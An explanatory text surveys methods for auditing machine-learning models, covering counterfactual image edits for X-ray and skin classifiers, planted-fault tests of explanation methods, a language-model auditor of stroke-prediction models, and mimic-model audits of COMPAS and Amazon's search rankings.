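An auditor can photograph a mole again under different conditions, but she can't add a lung tumour to a patient for a second X-ray. For many features she has to edit the existing image, and the edit may change more than she intends.

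Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *RoentMod*, a tool that adds signs of a disease to a real chest X-ray from a written instruction. They used it to test four existing models that each detect several diseases. Adding one disease also raised the models' scores for others, so the researchers concluded that the models probably use signs of one disease as evidence for another.

But the tool often added a second, unrequested problem. An enlarged heart appeared in 35–50% of the images when the instruction was to add some other disease, and in 92% when it was to add fluid in the lungs. Heart failure often causes such fluid, so that combination is at least realistic. In either case, a model that reports an enlarged heart after the edit may be correct.

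An edited image can look natural even if the tool changed more than the intended feature. A radiologist and a trainee judged about 93% of 800 edited images to be realistic, but they saw no real X-rays for comparison, which Cooke and colleagues say may have made the results too optimistic. They warn that the tool may also make subtle changes that people cannot see but a model can detect. One remedy is to put the control images through the same tool, with an instruction to add something harmless, so that any hidden traces appear in both sets.

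Realism can also conflict with keeping the edit small. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that the most realistic diseased image is not always the most useful one for an audit. An image close to the original that the classifier labels as diseased may be better, because it is easier to see what changed the output. But a network's output can also change in response to edits that would never occur in a clinic, so the auditor still has to check whether real patients' images vary in that way.

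### Five skin classifiers and two dermatologists

DeGrave later led an audit of five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless conditions that resemble it. The audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), combined generated images, medical judgement and an intervention test.

Two of the classifiers came from phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The researchers unpacked the apps' Android files and extracted the weights. Two others, ModelDerm and DeepDerm, were academic models with public weights. The researchers trained the fifth themselves, as a smaller version of a competition winner. Several developers of other models declined to share their weights, and ModelDerm's developers would not provide their latest version because they had commercial plans for it. As with the two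 apps, an outsider can sometimes get internal access without the developer's cooperation when a model runs on the customer's device, but not when it runs on a company's server.

For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator to make two versions of a skin photograph, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one as malignant. They trained it to produce images that looked real, received the intended classification and stayed close enough to the original to allow its reconstruction. An earlier form of the method also encouraged each version to resemble typical images with that classification, but they removed this incentive because it could introduce differences that the classifier ignored. They also compared the two generated versions with each other rather than with the original photograph, so that any change the generator made to every image would appear in both.

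Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible defects. They then independently compared the pairs for 192 photographs per classifier, without knowing which version the classifier considered malignant. They began by describing the differences in their own words, so they were not limited to a list of expected faults. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full comparison took each dermatologist roughly 24 hours. The audit needed ten generators, and each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

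The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion. Nearly all the classifiers associated it with melanoma, as dermatologists do. But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its texture, hair and pinkness. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), the journal version of the study, describes background skin texture and colour balance as undesirable features.

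The researchers then tested the effect of pinkness directly. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images in their collection by a fixed amount and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images got more benign predictions from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, as the generated pairs had suggested. A change in lighting or camera settings could therefore move the two classifiers' predictions in opposite directions.

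This is strong evidence for colour, because software can change it precisely and the researchers tested thousands of images. They had no reliable way to alter most of the other features one at a time, so the evidence for those comes only from the generated pairs. Dermatologists can also report only the differences they notice and can put into words.

One particularly serious untested finding is that darker background skin was more common in the versions the classifiers labeled malignant, especially for the competition model, whose training images showed only light skin. The generator may have changed skin tone and lighting together, so comparing the pairs cannot separate their effects. An auditor could begin to separate them by photographing the same patients under different lighting, which would change how dark their skin looked in the image without changing the skin itself.

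## Can explanations reveal a fault nobody suspected?

An intervention test can confirm that the knee network relies on the hospital tag, but the engineer has to suspect the tag first. Explanations are supposed to help engineers find faults they don't yet suspect, but it is hard to tell from real models whether they do, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults.

Researchers get round this by planting a known fault in a model, giving an inspector the model or its explanations, and checking whether the inspector finds the fault. Since they know the right answer, they can count the misses, and they can mix in sound models to count the false alarms. Successes such as the horse tag can't supply either number, because a fault that everyone missed never becomes a case study. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) also points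 out that interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown bugs.

### Faults in the data, the weights and the input

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in the training data, in the network's weights, and in the images the network received after training. They tested a wide range of feature attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and versions of LRP.

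To create one of the data faults, the researchers pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds well enough to correctly sort 97% of pictures showing only sky or only bamboo. The researchers then compared each method's maps with the map they would expect from a network that used only the background. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, so the maps showed the fault. This comparison favored the methods, because the researchers had weighted the expected map by what the same method highlighted in a bare background. Against a plain outline of the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

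Attributions were little help in detecting wrong labels. When the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, the attribution map for a mislabeled image looked much like the map from a network trained on the same image with its correct label (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99).

To test whether explanation methods can detect faults in the weights, researchers reset a trained network to random values one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. Some methods still produced almost the same map, including Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals, and some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). A method can't reveal a fault in layers that have no effect on its maps.

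Judging maps by eye can also mislead. For pictures of clothing, a network trained on ordinary photographs sometimes produced maps that looked like those from a network trained on clothing, even though the two sets of maps ranked the pixels quite differently.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a model for sale. Median ratings under the three attribution methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants said the second model's maps had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. As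 in the husky study, these visible mistakes made the participants' task easier than the engineer's.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In the 2022 study that the knee example comes from, Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens when the inspector doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, and to recognise ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

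They checked that each network had learned its signal by calculating a spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network had put in some other class, and added the signal to them:

spurious score = images that switch to the signal's class / all images tested

Adebayo and colleagues scored each network by the share of images that moved into a given class when a spurious signal was added. For example, if pasting a tag onto 200 hand X-rays moves 180 of them into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. Computing the score is an intervention test, which they could run only because they already knew the signal.

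They then measured how similar certain pairs of explanations were:

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty network's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal one that points only to the signal | The method shows the fault |
| Unknown signal | The faulty and sound networks' explanations of an image without the signal | Nothing alerts the inspector |
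| False alarm | The faulty and sound networks' explanations of an image with the signal | A sound network looks faulty |

For attribution maps, the measure of similarity was again SSIM. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for knee X-rays were:

| Method | Known tag | Unknown tag | False alarm, tag | Known blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
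| Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

An engineer looking at a tagged X-ray would therefore have a reasonable chance of seeing the tag on the map. The chance was better in hand X-rays, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81. The blur barely showed, even when the researchers knew it was there.

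Guided Backpropagation worked best when the tag was known, but it was also the most prone to false alarms. It hardly responds to a network's upper layers, so it may highlight a tag because the tag is conspicuous, whether or not the network uses it. The other methods had the same problem to a lesser degree. Even a sound network's maps somewhat resembled the ideal map of a faulty one, so when a map highlights a tag, an intervention test is still needed to check whether the network uses it.

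The scores for an unknown tag, around 0.33, are harder to interpret. They mean that the faulty and sound networks gave rather different maps even for X-rays without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. That is plausible, since a map of an X-ray without a tag has no tag to highlight, but the scores don't establish it. Two sound networks trained from different random weights might give maps that differ just as much, and the published table doesn't include that comparison.

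### Concepts and training examples

The 2022 study also tested TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures whether a chosen concept affects a prediction. The inspector collects images that show the concept, such as a hospital tag, and fits a linear classifier that separates the network's activations for those images from its activations for others. The classifier's weights give a direction, v, that stands for the concept. The sensitivity of a class to the concept is

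S = ∇f(h) · v

where h is the activations and f is the network's score for the class. If S is positive, moving the activations towards "tag" raises the score.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms than the maps. It did not detect the blur. When they supplied only parts of the hand, such as the finger joints and the wrist, a statistical test found no difference between the faulty and sound networks. TCAV can therefore check a suspicion, but somebody has to think of the tag first. A related method, ACE, removes that requirement by cutting images into segments and testing each one as a concept. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples that Adebayo and colleagues tried, and did not work for stripes or blur.

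Influence functions rank training images by estimating how much the error on a test image would change if each training image were given more weight. When the test image had a tag, the faulty network's top-ranked training images tended to have tags too, so an engineer who chose a tagged image and noticed the pattern could discover the fault. But a common quality check measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class, and this share was higher in faulty networks. An engineer who used that check could trust the faulty network more than the sound one.

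### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, on the same scale from 1 to 5. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals and others did not. A control group saw only the models' predictions. The median ratings were:

| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
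|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group conclusively rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the TCAV group did with one. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is effective when people don't know about the signal.

But the explanations did lower people's ratings of the faulty model. Without a warning, the median rating was 4 in the control group and 3 with each kind of explanation, and the paper marks all three of the lower ratings as statistically significant. Unlike the control group, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV also rated the sound model higher than the faulty one. Influence functions made people equally doubtful about both models, so they didn't help people tell the two apart.

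Certifying a model would require far more than a drop to the middle of the scale. Such a drop could be enough in a search for faults if it prompted the engineer to run more tests, but the ratings don't show whether anyone identified the signal. The ratings are also noisy, since the control group with a warning rated the faulty model a full point above the sound one for no obvious reason. Only 51 of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, while 52 were unfamiliar with the subject, so the results may not apply to experienced engineers.

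### Whether other attribution methods do better

All four attribution methods in the 2022 study use gradients. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (*Right for the Wrong Reason*, 2023) compared a wider range of methods on chest X-rays. They added a tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to training images of patients with enlarged hearts. For X-rays where the artefact changed the network's answer, they measured how much of the artefact fell within the top 10% of pixels on each attribution map.

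SHAP did best among the post-hoc methods. It was very good at finding tags but weak on the lines. The gradient methods did poorly, and Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the artefact. The choice of methods may therefore explain part of the negative result in the 2022 study. Attri-Net, an inherently interpretable network, did best overall, which supports Rudin's position.

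However, Sun and colleagues scored the maps on images that contained the artefact, using a program that was given the artefact's location. Their results show that SHAP is better at displaying a visible tag, but they do not show that a person would find a tag she did not suspect.

Casper and colleagues also tested attribution methods on pictures that contained the trigger for a fault. They had trained an image classifier to respond to hidden triggers, such as a smiley face that made it label any picture a bullfrog. Even with this advantage, most of the 16 methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier.

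### Training a classifier to read the explanations

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) respond to the 2022 study, objecting that its measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared across kinds of explanation. They demonstrate the first problem with artificial heatmaps. On the measure for unknown signals, ideal maps scored 0.991 and pure noise scored 0.996.

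Their alternative is to train a classifier to predict from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty or a sound network. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on networks that were not used to train it. A score of 0.5 is chance for any kind of explanation, and the noise maps scored 0.512.

The planted signals were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each signal, 100 faulty and 100 sound networks learned to recognise simple shapes. The classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested on explanations from the other 30. On dSprites, a set of flat shapes, it was right for 72% to 83% of maps from Integrated Gradients and 80% to 89% of rankings of influential training examples. On 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated solid objects, it was right for at least 98% of the maps.

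The most surprising results came from images that did not contain the signal and belonged to a class unrelated to it. On 3dshapes, the classifier was still right for at least 98% of the explanation maps for these images, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps that would reveal the fault to a person. Explanations of ordinary images can evidently contain information about an unknown signal.

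The experiment doesn't answer the practical objection, because the classifier learned from explanations of networks with the same planted signal that it later had to detect. To train one for the hospital tag, the engineer would need dozens of networks that she already knew relied on the tag. A more relevant experiment would train the classifier on squares and stripes and test it on noise. The images were also far simpler than X-rays, and scores for the same method differed a good deal between the two sets of shapes.

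### An AI auditor with 32 stroke models

An inspector who can query a model can look for faults without waiting for a revealing image. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, as the inspector. Their data came from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 facts about each patient at the start, such as age, blood pressure and loss of speech. They trained eight models on patients who joined up to March 1995. Four predicted death within six months, and four predicted death or dependency at six months. Each group had a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (a model people can read as a set of curves), a set of gradient-boosted decision trees and a neural network.

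They made three faulty copies of each model by adding a function δ to its predictions, measured in log odds:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. The subgroup faults lowered the log odds by 1, which would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. The second copy reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as drowsiness, so that it appeared to protect patients. The third had a sudden step in predicted risk, such as an increase for everyone over 69.

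GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were faulty. It could write code that sent invented patients to a model and received predictions, but it could not see the model's internals or any patient records. In each audit, it had to list the model's problems in a form that a program could check, and write a formula that reproduced the model's predictions. A typical audit took 16 minutes. The formulas were accurate, with an average R² of 0.976, but a typical one had 128 terms, so a doctor could hardly read it as an explanation.

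The auditor found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits of faulty models. All three misses involved the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the weakest risk factor. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 of 24 models, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted fault came first in the list.

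A script that used only queries found all 24 faults, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing the three kinds of fault and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to supply the risk factors from its own knowledge. Its instructions also named the three kinds of fault, although they did not mention that anyone had planted one. The study therefore shows that an AI can find a fault when it knows the general kind to look for, but it did not test the AI on a kind that nobody had mentioned.

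### Why 60% of the reports failed but only 15% had no basis

The auditor reported many other problems, and a program could check 1,089 of its reports. Under rules fixed before the audits, a reported step or subgroup passed if the model's average behaviour showed an effect of at least 0.25 in log odds in the reported direction. A reported reversal passed if the factor's average effect really was reversed. Sixty per cent of the reports failed. Liu and Yang then looked at why:

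| Result | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present on average but too small | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

If the auditor reports that the risk jumps by 0.15 at age 71 and the program measures exactly that jump, the report is correct but still fails because the jump is below 0.25. Nearly all the reports in the "too small" row described steps like this, with a median size of 0.15, enough to change a risk of 50% to about 54%. They came from the decision trees and boosting machines, whose predictions move in steps by design. Only the 15% of reports in the last row lacked support in the model, and some of those may be true for the particular invented patient the auditor was using.

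The 15% is a better estimate of how often the auditor was wrong, and the 60% is a better estimate of how often it reported something too minor or too local to pass. Liu and Yang chose the categories after seeing the results. The "too small" category also has no lower limit, so it includes some steps under 0.05 that no hospital would care about.

The auditor listed more problems for sound models than for faulty ones, with an average of 17 per audit against 10. It reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of sound models. In six of these audits, the first problem on the list passed the check, and in 11 it had no basis in the model. A hospital can't assume that the first item is a serious fault, but it can check every item with a few more queries before asking a doctor to read the list.

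### "Discoveries" that did not hold in later patients

The auditor also listed 601 relationships in the sound models as unexpected given medical knowledge. Liu and Yang tested whether these held in patients who joined the trial after March 1995. They counted a relationship as holding only if it had the predicted direction and was statistically significant after they adjusted for all 25 inputs.

Only 68 of the AI's relationships (11%) held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. An ordinary statistical scan of the training data produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. When the researchers kept only the relationships that also passed the test in the training data, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% for the AI and 30% for the scan. Most of the AI's relationships that held after this filter were also on the scan's list.

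The AI may have interpreted the models correctly despite the low rate, because an accurate description of an overfitted model will include chance patterns. Such patterns may be worth reporting as possible faults, but a doctor who took them for medical discoveries would usually be wrong. The rate may also be low because some real relationships were too weak to reach significance.

### Why the studies disagree

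| Study | Input | Inspector | What the inspector had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Images | 200 people | Finished explanations | No conclusive rejection without a warning |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Images of simple shapes | A classifier trained on the same signal | Finished explanations | Well above chance |
| Liu and Yang | Tables with 25 inputs | GPT-6 Astra | Unlimited choice of queries | 69 of 72 audits found the fault |

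The script found every fault in the stroke models without any AI, so intelligence can't be the main reason the AI did better than people. None of these studies let people query a model either, so they don't show that an AI is a better inspector than a person.

The form of the data probably matters more. Each stroke model has 25 named inputs, which make 300 pairs, so a program can try every input and many combinations. An X-ray has thousands of pixels and no input named "hospital tag", so someone has to think of checking for it.

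Active search also lets an auditor test new inputs, while finished explanations cover only the inputs someone already has. An auditor of a stroke model can invent an 80-year-old patient with any combination of symptoms and see what the model predicts. Being able to choose inputs seems to matter more than access to the model's internals. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, found that querying a model worked as well as having its weights on simulated clinical networks.

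The tasks differed in other ways that favoured the AI. It was told which three kinds of problem to look for and could list any number of problems, whereas the 200 people had to give a single rating. The faults in the stroke models were also mostly large and sharply defined, because the researchers added them directly to the predictions, while the networks in the 2022 study had learned theirs from images.

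In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tested an AI agent that searches for faults in image models, a combination missing from the table. The agent proposes a feature the model might rely on, generates or edits images to test the idea, and looks at the model's scores. It then checks its conclusion on new images with and without the feature, and starts again if the scores don't fit. The researchers built 130 models with planted faults, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from a beach.

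The agent's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than descriptions from agents that did not check their conclusions, so active search can work on images too. But the agent did less well when the fault went against common associations, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. Li and colleagues suggest that the associations its language model has learned limit which ideas the agent tests. Such an agent might readily propose a hospital tag as the cause of a fault but miss an odd effect of one scanner.

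They also built ten models that each relied on two features. The agent found both features in 80% of cases when the model needed both, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. If the knee network responded to either the tag or the darkness of the image, the engineer could find the tag, correct that fault and still have a network that relied on the scanner.

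## Auditing with queries or recorded outputs only

GPT-6 Astra could send the stroke models any number of invented patients, but many outside auditors can't query the model they are examining at all. A journalist examining COMPAS, for example, may be able to get past scores from a sheriff's office but has no way to request new ones. She can instead train a mimic model, which learns to reproduce the recorded scores, and study it.

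### Training and reading a mimic

The auditor needs a table of past cases that lists each person's features and score. She then takes four steps:

1. Choose a type of model that people can read, such as a linear formula or a set of curves.
2. Fit it to the scores, usually by making the average squared error as small as possible.
3. Measure its fidelity on cases that she kept out of the fitting.
4. Read off how the mimic's score changes with each feature.

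The average squared error is

(1/T) × Σ (S(x) − Ŝ(x))²

where S(x) is the black box's score for case x, Ŝ(x) is the mimic's score, and T is the number of cases. Unlike LIME's local model, a mimic has to cover every case.

An auditor with query access can run new cases through the black-box model and add the outputs to her data. With only recorded outputs, she is limited to the people who happened to be scored and the facts recorded about them.

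### Distill-and-Compare

A mimic shows how a score varies with age, for example, but not whether the variation is justified. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) therefore trains two readable models on the same records, a mimic that predicts the score and an outcome model that predicts what later happened, such as a new arrest.

Both are additive models of this form:

prediction = h₀ + Σ h_i(x_i) + Σ h_ij(x_i, x_j)

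Each h_i is a curve that shows the contribution of one feature, and each h_ij shows the joint effect of a pair. Since the contributions add up, an auditor can subtract one model's curve from the other's. If the mimic's curve is higher than the other model's for people over 70, the score assigns them a higher risk than their outcomes justify. An auditor could not compare two neural networks this directly.

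The two models also need a common scale. Tan and colleagues found that a Chicago Police risk score had little relation to outcomes when the score was below 350, but a steep positive relation above that. They transformed the score so that it was linear in the log odds of the outcome, then trained the mimic on the transformed score.

They checked the method on two scores whose workings were at least partly public. The first was a simple formula that estimates the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 records with 40 features, the mimic recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The second was the Chicago score, which the police say uses eight of the 16 features in the published data. The mimic gave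 weight only to those eight, and none to the others, which included race and sex.

These were favourable tests because the records contained the features that the scores used. The COMPAS records that ProPublica collected do not.

### What the mimic of COMPAS showed

The mimic and the outcome model estimated similar effects for prior offences and for ages from 20 to 70, but the mimic assigned higher risk to African Americans and lower risk to white defendants than the outcome model did. It also overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for 18- and 19-year-olds. There was less evidence about these groups, since only 3% of the people in the data were aged 18 to 20 and 19% were women.

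The mimic was not very faithful. Its typical error was about two points on COMPAS's ten-point scale, and a random forest, a more flexible model, did no better. More data would probably not have helped much. Adding about 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

The more likely problem is that COMPAS uses facts that the records lack. Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. Suppose a score uses drug history, and drug history predicts new arrests, but the auditor has no record of it. Her mimic model and her outcome model will tend to make larger errors for the same people. The two models' errors were correlated for COMPAS (0.10 to 0.13) and hardly at all for the other scores. The test cannot detect a missing feature that affects the score but doesn't predict the outcome. An auditor might particularly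 want to know about such a feature, since the company would have little excuse for using it.

An auditor can use the method without suspecting a particular problem beforehand. In data from the lending company Lending Club, the outcome model showed that a home mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than in later years. The effect was much smaller in the mimic, which may mean the company was slow to update its score.

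### Did COMPAS use race?

Tan and colleagues deliberately include race in the mimic. A score can be biased without using race, because other inputs carry some of the same information, and removing race from the inputs only makes the bias harder to find. But if the mimic gives weight to race, the auditor can't tell whether the score uses race or uses something correlated with race that is missing from her records.

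ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* had already raised this problem. Its reporters could not query COMPAS, but through a public records request they obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records. They fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 of these cases to predict who received a medium or high score rather than a low one. The regression included race, age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person later reoffended.

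From the coefficient of 0.477 for Black defendants, ProPublica concluded that they were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score. The 45% figure matches the regression's baseline case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faces a felony charge and does not reoffend. The coefficients give him a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black.

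Rudin calls this regression an explanation model that happened to use race, and suggests that this was the main flaw criminologists found in ProPublica's analysis. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to show what COMPAS itself does. According to its documentation, COMPAS adds together terms for age and for several groups of questions. If everything except age can only raise the score, the lowest score at each age shows the contribution of age alone.

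The documentation describes age's contribution as linear, but the lowest scores fell by 0.056 per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that. A regression that models age incorrectly can attribute some of age's effect to race. Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as linear in age. The published version uses three age bands, but these are also crude, since they treat an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old alike.

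They then subtracted the effect of age and trained several models, with and without race, to predict what remained of the score. Including race made little difference. For every model that used race, another model without it was nearly as accurate. The typical error of a random forest, for instance, fell from 0.533 to 0.524 when race was added. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

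This conclusion is also uncertain, because the researchers had none of COMPAS's 12 items on work and education or its 10 on substance abuse. One of these items is about how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage, which could easily be related to race. Rudin and colleagues accept that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their account. They also object to using additive models with ProPublica's limited features, as Tan and colleagues did. If age is related to the missing answers, a mimic's age curve will include some of the effect of those answers.

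### How a group can predict a score that ignores it

An invented example shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Suppose a score uses only prior arrests, and is "high" for anyone with many and "low" for everyone else. In group A, 60% of people have many prior arrests, and in group B, 20% do.

An auditor who has the scores and the groups but no arrest records will find that 60% of group A and 20% of group B score high. A mimic trained on this data will use group membership to predict a gap of 40 percentage points, although the score does not use group membership.

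If she gets complete arrest records, the gap disappears among people with the same record. But suppose the records miss the arrests of a quarter of the people who have many. Out of 100 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Few arrests in the records | 55 | 85 |
| Of these, really have many and score high | 15 | 5 |
| Share with a high score | 27% | 6% |

Among people who look identical in the auditor's data, those in group A are far more likely to score high. After "controlling for" arrests, she still finds a gap of 21 points that seems to come from group membership.

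If she could query the score, she could change the group and see that the result stayed the same. That would correct one mistake, but she might then wrongly conclude that the score disadvantages no group. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, point out that explanations from queries show only the effects of a model's explicit inputs. In their simulated hiring data, a person's work experience depends partly on gender. A model that uses only experience can therefore disadvantage one gender, but a plot of its predictions against its inputs would not show this, because gender is not an input. Such plots can also hide effects by averaging over people. In the simulation, the chance of an interview rises with age for one gender and falls with age for the other.

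Group A's 40-point gap is real, whatever its cause. Whether it is unfair depends on facts that can't be determined from the score, such as whether police arrest people in group A more readily for the same behaviour.

### What the error rates show regardless

ProPublica also counted how often COMPAS was wrong. These figures don't depend on a regression or on any explanation of the score:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
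|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score among people who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low score among people who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended among people with a medium or high score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

"Reoffended" here means a new arrest within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. This would be true even if the formula turned out to use only age and prior offences.

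People still disagree about whether the difference makes COMPAS unfair. The last row shows that a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. The error rates therefore show which group the mistakes harmed more, but not what in the formula caused those mistakes.

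ProPublica matched scores to criminal histories by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. That error rate is much too low to explain the difference between 45% and 23%.

### Five mimics of Amazon's rankings

An auditor can query a mimic as often as she likes, so it doesn't have to be readable. She can train a complicated one and explain it with LIME or SHAP. But that adds a second approximation, because the explanation may misrepresent the mimic, and the mimic may misrepresent the black box.

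The news organisation The Markup used this approach in 2021 to investigate whether Amazon favours its own products in search results. Its reporters could not query the ranking system with invented products, so they collected the top two products from many real searches. They trained a random forest to predict which of the two came first and explained it with SHAP. The most important feature was whether the product was an Amazon brand, followed by its reviews.

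Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, repeated the audit with four other mimics. All five were about equally accurate, but they reached their predictions in different ways. The table gives their accuracy and the share of importance that each one gave to four of its seven features:

| Mimic | Accuracy | Amazon brand | Sold by Amazon | Reviews | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
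| The Markup's random forest | 69% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Random forest, default settings | 69% | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Logistic regression | 71% | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 72% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 69% | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The L1 penalty pushes weak coefficients to zero, while the L2 penalty only shrinks them. The forests and the regressions measure importance differently, so the order of the features within each row is more informative than comparing numbers between rows.

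The default forest gave almost a quarter of the total feature importance to a column of random numbers, which can't have influenced Amazon. Importance here measures how much each feature helped the forest fit its training data, and a forest can use random numbers to memorise individual cases.

Rawal and colleagues conclude that a company could contest such an audit by choosing a different mimic. This is a serious problem for The Markup's second-ranked feature but much less of one for its main finding, because all five mimics put Amazon's own brands first. An auditor can protect herself by training several mimics and reporting only the findings they agree on. She should also report the mimics' accuracy. Each of these mimics got the order wrong in at least 28% of the pairs, so none of them fully captured how Amazon's system worked.

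### Rule of Thumb

Rawal and colleagues propose a method, also called Rule of Thumb, that explains recorded outputs directly. It asks how much an observer's estimate of the output should change when she learns the value of a feature. It uses a sum that has to work for any subset J of the features:

C(x) ≈ F(G + Σ f_j(x_j)), adding only the features j in J

C(x) is the black box's output, and G is the best estimate for someone who knows nothing about the case. The importance of feature j is f_j(x_j), the amount to add to the estimate after learning that feature's value. F leaves the sum unchanged for a numerical output and converts it to a probability for a yes-or-no output.

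The method chooses the functions f_j that minimize the average error over all cases and all subsets of features, with each feature included at random. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so in practice the program hides a few random features at each training step.

The Rule of Thumb method requires no new queries, whereas SHAP by default calls the model 500 times for each prediction it explains, and LIME calls it 5,000 times for a text. In a test on court judgments, SHAP took an average of 1,320 seconds per explanation. Rule of Thumb took 1,160 seconds for the first explanation and less than 0.0001 seconds for each later one.

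The method could also suit regulators. Rawal and colleagues note that Article 74(12) of the EU's AI Act gives authorities access to the datasets behind a high-risk system, but normally not the right to run new inputs through it.

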